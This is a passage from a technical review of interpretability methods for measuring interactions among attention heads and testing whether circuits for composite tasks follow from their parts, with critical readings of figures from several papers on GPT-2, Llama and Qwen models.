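- Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) introduced, finds the scores whose sums best approximate F over all subsets, and has the same requirement about the total.

Researchers also choose the largest group that gets its own score. If they stop at pairs, a three-way effect must be included in the scores of smaller groups or left out. In three-way parity, a pair interacts only when the third input is already present, and then by ±1/2. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit, and the third input comes before that unit in half of all orders, so each pair scores ±1/4. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the two inputs separate, and the third comes before both in a third of orders, so each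 pair scores ±1/6. The three Shapley-Taylor scores add up to ±1/2, the true total, while the three Shapley interaction scores add up to ±3/4. If triples are scored too, the Shapley-Taylor index assigns the whole ±1/2 to the triple and zero to each pair.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. Some indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give zero for every pair in three-way parity. Others, including the Shapley interaction index, give +1/4 when the parity is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. Someone who reads positive scores as synergy and negative ones as redundancy would therefore describe the same mechanism as synergistic on half the inputs and redundant on the other half.

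The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure on a minimal example, not a general impossibility. They expect the same failure wherever all the interaction is among three or more inputs and every smaller effect is zero. Their proof that the pair scores are zero also assumes that the indices score triples as well as pairs, so a researcher who looked at the triple's score would find the effect that a report listing only pairs misses.

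The paper also reports that, in small networks trained on three-way parity, its own method recovered up to 411 times as much signal as the pair scores. That ratio means little because, for some of the indices, the pair scores it divides by should be zero. For the Shapley interaction index, the pair scores should be ±1/4, giving a ratio of about 2, but the paper again reports 411, perhaps because positive and negative scores cancelled in an average.

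### Smallest, largest and stand-alone gain

The alternative that Aghilar and colleagues propose gives each component three numbers. They measure the component's gain, which is how much restoring it reduces the model's error, in every context. They keep three of these gains: the smallest, the largest, and the stand-alone gain, for which all the other components under study are ablated. Then

unique contribution = smallest gain

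redundancy = stand-alone gain − smallest gain

synergy = largest gain − stand-alone gain

An input's unique, redundant and synergistic contributions add up to the largest reduction in error that adding the input can produce. In three-way parity, the expected squared error is 1/2 until all three inputs are present, when it falls to 0. Adding an input therefore reduces the error by 1/2 if the other two are present and by nothing otherwise, so each input's contributions are 0 unique, 0 redundant and 1/2 synergistic.

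The method adapts an earlier one that Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024) describe in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*. They tested the earlier method on a target built from inputs with known effects. It correctly classified an independent input as purely unique, and two inputs that affect the target only through their product as purely synergistic. But they fitted a new predictor to every subset of inputs, which measures what some model could learn from each subset. Aghilar and colleagues instead keep the trained model fixed and replace the missing parts, as a circuit study must.

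With only two components, the three numbers give no more information about the interaction than the signed number does. Each component has two gains, one without its partner and one with it. The difference counts as synergy if the partner raises the gain and as redundancy if the partner lowers it, so one of the two is always zero. Van Santen and colleagues prove this for the version of the method that measures information in bits. That version therefore finds neither redundancy nor synergy in the last row of the table above, although one bit of each is present.

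With three or more components, a component can be redundant with some and synergistic with others. The method can show both, but it is still a summary. A full account in the style of Williams and Beer includes mixed cases, such as information available either from one input alone or from two others in combination. This account has 4 parts for two inputs, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

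### Ten heads in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token groups. They mean-ablated each of the 1,024 possible subsets and measured the logit difference, averaging over 30 prompts and repeating the procedure with five sets of prompts. This took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

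| Head | Group | Stand-alone gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 |

The paper's finding that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect alone is correct for 9.9 and 4.11, but head 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.235 on its own. This effect is larger than that of S-inhibition head 7.3, which raises the logit difference by 0.222.

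"Alone" is also used unusually here, to mean that the head is the only one of the ten still working. That probably explains why head 9.9 gains nothing, although it had the largest denoising effect of any head in the experiments by Vaidvanathan and colleagues. Denoising inserts an output that the head computed with the S-inhibition heads' help, whereas here the head works without them. Head 4.11 ranked high by noising because noising removes it from an intact model, so that result does not contradict its stand-alone gain of −0.020.

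Head 9.6 shows a problem with the definition of redundancy. Its redundancy is 0.153 − (−1.214), or about 1.37, which is about nine times its stand-alone gain. In the original sense of redundancy, a component cannot share more than it provides. Most of the 1.37 comes from harm the head does in some contexts, not from duplicating another head's work.

Aghilar and colleagues calculate each pair's interaction in every context. They report the largest positive value as synergy and the size of the most negative value as redundancy. The table gives averages over the pairs in each category, alongside results from a later test on 26 heads.

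| Pairs | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate token with S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

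The first three rows of the ten-head results fit the circuit diagram. In that diagram, the S-inhibition heads depend on the induction and duplicate token heads, and heads 3.0 and 5.5 send similar signals to the S-inhibition heads.

The next two rows don't match the paper's text, which describes pairs within the name mover and S-inhibition groups as dominated by redundancy, as predicted. In both groups, synergy is higher than redundancy. The text also lists heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, at 0.193 after subtracting redundancy. That cannot be right, because the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.380 on the same measure.

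### What a maximum over contexts does

Each pair of the ten heads has 256 contexts, one for every combination of the other eight being present or missing. A pair that interacts in only one context can get the same score as a pair that interacts equally strongly in all of them. The context with the largest value may also be one in which most of the circuit is missing, which never happens when the model runs normally. And because each value comes from a limited number of prompts, taking the largest tends to select values inflated by chance.

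A score near zero is therefore more informative than a high one. The redundancy of 0.003 between induction and S-inhibition heads means that they hardly substitute for each other in any context tested, whereas the synergy of 0.383 means only that they cooperate in at least one. For the name movers, both scores are well above zero, so the relation changes with the context, and neither "redundant" nor "synergistic" describes it fully. An average over contexts, or the value in the intact model, would show which relation is more typical.

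Adding heads to the test adds contexts, so in a full search the largest value for a pair could not fall and a head's smallest gain could not rise. In the 26-head results, however, the average synergy for the same six pairs of S-inhibition heads falls from 0.200 to 0.148, and head 9.6's smallest gain rises from −1.214 to −1.061. With about 67 million subsets, the search was almost certainly incomplete, though different prompts could also account for part of the change. The 26 heads also differ slightly from the published circuit, as they include heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 but leave out 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9.

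Induction and S-inhibition heads are still clearly synergistic in the larger test, which covers 16 such pairs. This agrees with the cross-interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured by patching. The redundancy between duplicate token and induction heads was based on a single pair and does not generalise: the 12 pairs in the larger test show almost as much synergy as redundancy. Name movers and S-inhibition heads both switch from more synergy to slightly more redundancy.

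The strongest redundancy the paper highlights among the 26 heads is between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers, whose synergy minus redundancy averages −0.877. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, and this dependence looks like backup, as it did in the patching experiments. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, raises the logit difference by 1.052 when it is the only one of the 26 still working, but lowers it by 2.016 in its worst context.

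## Finding interactions without testing every combination

Aghilar and colleagues took about 21 minutes to test all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 small. Tests on all 144 heads at the same speed would take much longer:

| Groups to test | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,296 | 3.5 hours |
| Triples | 487,344 | 1 week |
| All subsets | about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> | about 10<sup>36</sup> years |

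Faster hardware would make it feasible to test the pairs and triples, but not the last row. The numbers also grow quickly with model size. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

Wang and colleagues avoided testing every combination in GPT-2 small by using the heads' functions to guess where to look for interactions, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues note that this approach does not scale.

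A method can learn all 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> interaction terms from a smaller number of measurements only if the terms have some structure. Researchers usually propose that nearly all of them are close to zero.

### Whether only a few interactions matter

Some of the best evidence for this proposal concerns words in the input, not components of the model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked random sets of words in film reviews and recorded how a sentiment classifier's output changed. They fitted a simpler model to the results and wrote it as a sum of terms, one for each word or group of words. About 200 of these terms were enough to match the fitted model's accuracy, although a 256-word review has 32,640 pairs of words, not counting larger groups.

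The interactions also tended to be hierarchical, meaning that when a group had a large term, smaller groups inside it did too. Butler and colleagues took the groups with the largest terms, removed one word at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining group also had one of the largest terms. It did more than 80 per cent of the time, for both reviews and image captions. This figure includes single words, which pass almost automatically because nothing remains when the word is removed, so the rate for groups of two or more words may be lower.

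When interactions are hierarchical, a search needs fewer tests because it can start from the single parts that matter and build up. Such a search would probably miss three-way parity, in which no single part or pair has an effect of its own. Redundancy among three heads, any one of which is enough for a task, is easier to find. If each test removes a random half of all the heads, any given two of the three are both missing in a quarter of the tests, and in those tests removing the third has a visible effect.

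Butler and colleagues also applied their method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice exam questions. They could prune more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they modeled only single effects, and interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers. This is direct evidence that interactions matter in a larger model, and nobody had to label the heads first to find them. But the method only returns groups of heads with a number for each group, so researchers still have to work out how the heads in a group work together.

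Interactions may matter less to someone who only wants to find the important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that estimates only the individual effects of heads, and calls modelling interactions unnecessary for its purpose. Using 300 tests across all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the search found five heads whose removal hurt performance on school mathematics problems about as much as removing five heads found by ProxySPEX. The comparison favoured each method in some respects. ProxySPEX had 500 tests but searched only 96 heads, and Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 tests in their own similar experiments, which searched three layers.

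### Recovering interactions from mixed measurements

Suppose a researcher changes heads 2 and 5 together and the output falls by 3. If the heads don't interact, their separate effects add up to 3, but the researcher can't tell from this one test how much each head contributed. More tests on different, overlapping groups give more equations. Solving for the separate effects normally takes as many equations as unknowns, but far fewer are enough if nearly all the unknowns are zero. Statisticians call this sparse recovery.

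Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, extends the equations to pairs:

change in output ≈ sum of *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* over components + sum of *a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>ij</sub>* over pairs

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is how far the test moves component *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>* is that component's own effect, and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the interaction between components *i* and *j*. The researcher chooses the *a*'s, measures the change in output, and solves for the *x*'s.

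Erramilli first tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, whose output follows a known formula. Of the 2,080 possible terms (64 single effects and 2,016 pair effects), only four were real: two single effects, a pair whose members do nothing separately, and a pair that imitates redundancy. The recovery algorithm repeatedly picks the term that best explains the remaining error, then refits all the terms picked so far. It found nearly all the real pairs and predicted at least 95 per cent of the variation in new tests after 64 tests with smaller changes to the components, or 72 with larger ones. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 tests. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variation even with 256 tests, because single effects cannot reproduce an interaction.

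A rule of thumb shows why so few tests were enough. To find *k* real terms among *N* candidates, one needs roughly

*k* × ln(*N*/*k*)

tests, which is 25 in this case. The rule leaves out constants and noise, so the actual number was nearly three times as high. For all the single, pair and triple terms of GPT-2 small's heads, *N* is 497,784. The rule gives about 47 tests if four terms are real and about 3,450 if 500 are. The cost therefore depends much more on how many interactions there really are than on how many there could be.

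The artificial system had the structure that the method assumes. Its formula contained only four terms and no interaction among three components, so the method's success on it does not show whether trained networks are equally simple. The method would miss a three-way interaction unless the researcher added a term for every triple. If two components change together in every test, the equations cannot separate their individual effects from their interaction. At some noise levels, the algorithm could still identify the right pairs, but its estimates were too inaccurate to predict new tests.

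Erramilli then studied the three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304 on average, and removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these two groups were independent, removing both would raise it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. The difference, 1.830, is the interaction between them, compared with about 1.08 between the name movers and the backups. The interaction with the negative name movers was also the larger of the two in all eight prompt formats, and when Erramilli replaced outputs with zeros instead of averages.

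In a separate test, Erramilli removed 239 different subsets of these 13 heads and tried to predict the results for subsets left out of the fitting.

| Terms in the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Separate group effects only | 75.2% |
| Plus name movers with backups | 77.4% |
| Plus name movers with negative name movers | 88.7% |
| Plus all three pairs of groups | 90.7% |

Thirteen heads have 8,192 subsets, yet the effects of three groups, plus three corrections, predict most of what happens. This rule of combination is manageable, and it supports premise 3 in a form that allows for known interactions. But the rule is incomplete, because when Erramilli removed all three groups, interactions between pairs did not account for an effect of 0.319, or 0.601 when zeros replaced the outputs. Erramilli measured the relations between groups that Wang and colleagues had already found,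 so the experiment did not discover any interactions. Nobody has yet shown that the 64-component result carries over to unlabelled heads in a trained model.

On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, accounting for interactions made no detectable difference to predictions. Erramilli pushed the residual stream at eight layers along directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. Single effects explained 98.29 per cent of the variation in new tests, and adding all 28 pairwise interactions raised this only to 98.35 per cent. This shows that some interventions on a large model combine almost additively. It doesn't show that the model's components do, because each push changed a direction chosen for its connection with refusal, which is very different from removing an attention head.

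The number of interactions also depends on the choice of parts. Erramilli compiled a small transformer that detects the letter A followed by the letter B. When the list of parts included the finished detector, single effects predicted the detector's output perfectly. When the list for the same network included only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", single effects explained about half of the variation, and adding the interaction between the two parts raised this to 100 per cent. A search that finds many interactions among heads may therefore mean that heads are the wrong parts, as Wimsatt's argument about aggregativity would suggest.

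### Labelling connections as AND, OR or ADDER

Another shortcut replaces the size of an interaction with its type. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* runs two searches for important connections between components, one by noising and one by denoising, and compares the results:

- A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
- A connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
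- A connection that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

This takes at most twice as much computation as an ordinary search. To check the labels, the experimenters removed one or both of two connections leading into the same component of GPT-2 small. They then measured how much the component still affected the output, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Label | Both kept | One removed | Both removed |
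|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0 |

The AND and OR labels fit what researchers know about the indirect object circuit. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head that both feed an induction head. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The labels come closer to an explanation than a list of numbers does, because they describe how a component uses its inputs.

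The proportions of the three types are much less certain. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, they depend on the method used to find the circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP estimates their effects from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep.

| Search method | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 25.9% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| EAP | 32.1% | 24.6% | 43.3% |
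| Edge Pruning | 22.2% | 17.3% | 60.5% |

The share of connections that simply add up ranges from under a third to over 60 per cent for the same model and task, so none of these figures can be used to estimate how much the model's components interact. Part of the problem is that the labels depend on the relative sizes of the two searches. If denoising returns many more connections than noising, some ADDER connections will appear only in the denoising results and be labelled OR. The paper's remedy is to make both searches return about the same number of connections. That would also make the numbers of AND and OR connections about equal, since the shared connections count towards both searches. The ACDC row has 259 AND connections and 429 OR connections, so some of the OR connections may really be ADDER connections.

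The method assumes that each connection has only one kind of relation, so it can mislabel a mixture as simple addition. Suppose that A forms an AND gate with B and an OR gate with C, and that a later component adds the two results. Noising A alone lowers the total from 2 to 1, and denoising A alone raises it from 0 to 1. Both searches therefore find A and it is labeled ADDER, even though it interacts with B and C. Inputs to an XOR gate get the same label, because changing either one always changes the output. The paper acknowledges that its comparison cannot identify XOR gates.

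Even so, the combined search finds parts of the mechanism that noising misses. Removing a 1,000-connection circuit found with EAP left the model with 39 per cent accuracy on the indirect object task when the search used noising, 29 per cent when it used denoising, and 26 per cent when it used both. Most of the improvement over noising therefore comes from finding the OR gates.

### Choosing all the components at once

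Instead of measuring interactions, one can choose the components together and let the interactions affect the choice. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, do this by mixing noise into the output of every head:

new output = λ × original output + (1 − λ) × noise

Each head has its own λ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts all of them together. One part of the training objective rewards the noisy model for matching the original's answers, and the other penalises it for letting information through. Heads that are necessary for the task end up with a high λ, and the circuit consists of the heads with the highest values. The same procedure works for connections, and it does not require a corrupted prompt during training.

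A head's λ depends on what it contributes alongside the other heads, because they are noisy too. The method does not limit how many components may interact, but it assumes that a small set of them can reproduce the behaviour. On the indirect object task, IBCircuit recovered the heads in the published circuit better than three earlier methods did. On the greater-than task, it did worse than ACDC, especially when the circuit had to be small. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder to learn because it has many correct answers.

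IBCircuit also worked on GPT-2 XL, which has about 2.2 million connections. When it kept between 30,000 and 70,000 of them, it preserved a higher logit difference than EAP did. But it probably handles redundancy badly. If either of two heads can do the same job, keeping both lets through more information without improving the answers much, so the penalty favours dropping one. IBCircuit also gives only one weight per head or connection, so you can't tell from the weights whether two heads with high weights depend on each other.

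### Sampled sets and witnesses

JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed, addresses redundancy more directly by removing sets of heads and rewarding the sets that do the most damage. (In computer science, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.) It works as follows:

1. Every head starts with the same score.
2. The program draws sets of heads at random, favouring those with higher scores.
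3. It gives all the heads in a set their corrupted values at once and measures the fall in the logit difference.
4. It raises the scores of heads that make the damage larger, using gradients to estimate each head's influence.
5. After a number of steps it moves on to smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
6. It ranks the heads by the gradients recorded during training, and the top *n* heads form the circuit of size *n*.

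Removing large sets of heads can reveal damage that occurs only when several are missing, and removing smaller sets helps show which heads were responsible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding one odd ball among twelve by weighing groups of decreasing size.

The program can also hold some later heads, called witnesses, at their clean values so that they cannot compensate for the damage. If M is the set of patched heads and W the set of witnesses, the effect is

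Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

For example, when the backup heads are the witnesses, removing the name movers has its full effect. Averaging over many choices of witnesses therefore raised the name movers' effect in GPT-2 small from 0.14 to 1.16, above that of the backups.

This result is the best argument for witnesses, but it doesn't test the full method, because researchers had already identified the two groups that were scored. In the main comparison, the default settings for all three models use no witnesses. Holding every eligible later head fixed seemed to lower all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, although the estimated differences are smaller than their margins of error. One likely reason for any loss is that witnesses block more than compensation. An S-inhibition head works by steering the name movers, so holding them fixed also removes most of its real effect.

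Vaidyanathan and colleagues judge a circuit by two measures besides faithfulness:

necessity = loss from removing the circuit ÷ loss from removing all heads

specificity = necessity (at most 1) − average necessity of the same heads for other tasks

For each other task, a negative value counts as zero. The knockout figures for the indirect object circuit's 26 heads give a necessity of 4.75 ÷ 3.68, or 1.29. Measuring specificity helps rule out circuits whose removal does damage only because they contain heads the model uses for everything. On Qwen3 1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best method's necessity in four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative in three.

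The table gives averages over five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with extra weight on small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution, another trained method, patches everything outside the circuit instead of the circuit itself.

| Ranking | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
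| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than noising each head separately, which ignores combinations. The top row has a clearer lead in specificity, but its scores are biased upward because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores that the table reports. They regard the benefit of starting with large sets as the clearest sign that combinations matter. Large sets improved all three measures on all three models, but each of the nine estimated improvements is less than one standard deviation from zero.

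On Llama 3.1 8B, the practical advantage is speed. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head, because the compute needed for training does not grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models, training was slower than noising. Witnesses looked most useful on Qwen3, where they gave the highest specificity on all five tasks but somewhat reduced necessity and faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they did not investigate this.

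JuntaLearner allows for interactions among more than two components, but it can learn only from the combinations it happens to draw. At the start of training on GPT-2 small, a random set of 20 heads contains a given pair about once in 54 draws and a given triple about once in 430. A triple whose members have no effect separately could therefore go unnoticed while the sets are large, and it becomes even less likely to be drawn as the sets shrink.

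The final ranking also does not show which heads interact. A researcher could use it to choose which heads to test and then measure their interactions directly. The top 26 heads form 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, and testing them all would take about an hour at the speed of the ten-head experiment. But this would cover only interactions inside the circuit, not those between the circuit and the rest of the model.

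## Comparing the circuit for a combined task with the union of its parts

Researchers can test premise 4, that circuits for combined tasks follow from the circuits for their parts, without measuring any interactions. They find a circuit for each atomic task (one with a single step or rule) and for a composite task that requires several of those steps or rules, then compare the circuits' components. If the composite task relies on many components that appear in none of the atomic circuits, someone who studied only the atomic tasks would have missed part of the mechanism.

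The comparison takes one search per task, which requires far less computation than testing groups of components. But a list of components leaves out how they affect each other, so two circuits can have the same components and still work differently.

### The bridge fraction

The union circuit contains every component that appears in at least one of the atomic circuits. The joint circuit is the one that researchers find directly on the composite task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, define the bridge fraction as the share of the joint circuit that lies outside the union circuit:

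bridge fraction = components in the joint circuit but not in the union ÷ all components in the joint circuit

They built on Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, who had combined circuits by treating them as sets.

The bridge fraction is an entanglement index, meaning any score of how far the circuit for two tasks together differs from the prediction based on their separate circuits. There is no standard formula for such an index, so "entanglement" scores in two papers may measure different things.

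Suppose a model has 144 heads, like GPT-2 small. The circuit for task A has 20 heads, the circuit for task B has 30, and they share 10, so the union has 40. The joint circuit has 50 heads, of which 35 are in the union. The other 15 give a bridge fraction of 15/50, or 0.30. Since 104 of the model's heads lie outside the union, 50 heads drawn at random would have a bridge fraction of about 0.72 on average. The joint circuit therefore overlaps with the union much more than a random set of the same size would.

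The sizes of the circuits also set a minimum for the bridge fraction. If the joint circuit has 50 heads and the union has 40, at least 10 heads must lie outside the union, so the bridge fraction is at least 0.20. The sizes usually depend on a cutoff that the researcher chose. If a stricter cutoff removed 10 of the 15 outside heads from the joint circuit, the bridge fraction would fall to 5/40, or 0.125, with no change in the model.

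A more common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The same example gives these values:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge fraction | 15/50 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Share of the union that the joint circuit leaves out | 5/40 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
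| Jaccard index of the joint circuit and the union | 35/55 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Jaccard index of the two atomic circuits | 10/40 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The Jaccard index penalises missing components as much as extra ones. If the union has 40 heads and the joint circuit consists of 20 of them, their Jaccard index is only 0.5, even though the combined task needs no new heads. The bridge fraction is 0, which makes it the better measure of whether a combined task needs additional components. But the bridge fraction doesn't show which parts of the union the task leaves out, so a full comparison needs both measures.

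Overlap of either kind is a weak guide to function. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore reports it alongside cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task reproduces the model's behaviour on another. The two measures can diverge. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, such as indirect object sentences with two people and with three. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 when each circuit worked on the other's variant and 0.55 when only one did. It was 0.45 when neither did, but only seven pairs were in that group.

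### Why the value can be too low or too high

The parts can combine non-additively even when the bridge fraction is 0. In the earlier example, a neuron outputs only the excess of its input over 1. In task A, one head adds 1.5 to the input, and the neuron outputs 0.5. In task B, a different head adds 1.5, and the neuron again outputs 0.5. A composite prompt activates both heads, so the input is 3 and the output is 2, twice the sum of the separate outputs. The joint circuit contains only the two heads and the neuron, all of which are already in the atomic circuits, so the bridge fraction is 0.

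New connections between old components go unnoticed for the same reason. "Subtract, then multiply" and "multiply, then subtract" might use the same components connected differently. This would also count against premise 4, but researchers can detect it only if they compare connections as well as components.

The value is also low whenever the atomic circuits cover most of the model, which happens easily if each MLP block counts as one component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, at this level, even unrelated tasks have circuits with largely the same MLP blocks, so the union of these circuits would leave out little that any composite task could use.

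Unstable searches raise the bridge fraction. If two searches on the same task find circuits of 50 heads that share 40, the second circuit has a bridge fraction of 0.20 relative to the first, even though the task hasn't changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists such instability among the open problems of circuit research. A fair test would be to extract each atomic circuit again and measure how much of the new version lies outside the original union. Only a bridge fraction well above that baseline would suggest that the composite task needs components that the atomic tasks don't.

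### Pooling two tasks does not combine them

The lowest bridge fractions come from an experiment in which no prompt required two tasks at once. Rai and colleagues used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. They pooled equal numbers of examples from two tasks, searched for a single circuit using the pooled examples, and compared its connections with those of the circuits for each task alone. Across the models, search methods and pairs of tasks tested, 88 to 99 per cent of the pooled circuit's connections belonged to at least one of the separate circuits, which is equivalent to a bridge fraction of 0.01 to 0.12.

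For addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled circuit's connections divide as follows:

| Also found in | Share of the pooled circuit |
|---|---|
| Both separate circuits | 28% |
| The addition circuit only | 15% |
| The entity binding circuit only | 55% |
| Neither | 2% |

This looks like strong support for premise 4, but the method makes a low value almost inevitable. The search scores each connection on each prompt and then averages the scores. With equal numbers of examples,

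pooled score = (average score on task A + average score on task B) ÷ 2

The pooled score cannot exceed the larger of the two averages, so a connection that matters little to both tasks cannot matter much to the pool. The few new connections are probably ones that just missed the cutoff in both separate searches. Suppose that cutoff is 10. A connection that scores 9 on both tasks misses both circuits, but its pooled score is 9, which ranks it above a connection that scores 12 on one task and 0 on the other. The first connection can therefore enter the pooled circuit without interacting with anything.

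In a composite prompt, both mechanisms run in the same pass through the model. One can change the other's input, and the result of one step may have to reach the next, so the scores on such prompts need not be an average of the atomic scores. In the threshold neuron example, each pooled prompt would activate only one of the two heads, so none would produce the extra output.

Rai and colleagues designed the experiment to show that a faithful circuit can be a mixture of separate mechanisms, which it did, and not to test composition. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with everything ablated, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The pooled circuit scored 0.70 on entity binding and 0.92 on addition, and the circuit found on addition alone also scored 0.92 on addition. Only 43 per cent of the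 pooled circuit's connections were also in the addition circuit, which was the same size. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore either unnecessary or replaceable, and two circuits with low overlap can perform similarly.

### Two-step arithmetic

Problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 require two tasks, because the model has to subtract to get 16, which appears nowhere in the prompt, and then multiply that by 45. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the circuit for these problems with the union of two others, one for addition and subtraction and one for multiplication and division. They ranked connections by importance, using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one, and counted how many of the top connections two circuits shared.

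| Circuits compared | Shared in top 100 | Shared in top 500 | Shared in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step problems | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union's overlap with the two-step circuit is higher than in both controls, but 530 of the two-step circuit's top 1,000 connections are missing from the union's top 1,000. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the union effectively represents the circuit for the combined task. Some of the missing connections may appear lower in the union's ranking, so 0.53 is an upper limit on the bridge fraction.

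The controls also leave out the most useful comparison, which is between each atomic circuit on its own and the two-step circuit. Neither control involves the two-step circuit, so they show only that circuits for two different kinds of problem share fewer connections than the union and the two-step circuit do. Without the missing comparison, we can't tell whether the union predicts the two-step circuit better than its parts do. If the addition and subtraction circuit alone shared 65 of the top 100 connections with the two-step circuit, adding the other circuit would have helped very little.

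A practical test gave a more favourable result. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the two-step problems with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They used circuits to choose five layers to give larger matrices. Accuracy was 67.2 per cent with layers chosen from the two-step circuit, 65.5 per cent with layers chosen from the union, and 62.3 per cent with layers chosen at random. The union is therefore a reasonable guide to where training should concentrate. But choosing five layers requires much less detail than explaining how the model gets the 16 from the subtraction to the multiplication.

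### Synthetic proofs

Sheng and Fu trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next command in short logic proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The four atomic tasks included proving "*p* and *q*" from a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. Five composite tasks nested these rules, so Sheng and Fu knew exactly which rules each one combined. For example, to prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" without a proof of *r*, the model must choose the left side of the "or" and then build the "and" inside it. Random names and irrelevant premises made it harder to memorise answers.

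Sheng and Fu trained each model with supervised learning, then with reinforcement learning on composite tasks only. The supervised stage covered atomic tasks, composite tasks, or a curriculum that began with atomic tasks and gradually added composite ones. They repeated this with moderate and extensive variation in how the problems were presented, five levels of sparsity (the share of weights fixed at zero) and three random seeds. To find a circuit, they trained a mask to select neurons and attention output channels that preserved the model's answer when all the others were set to their average values.

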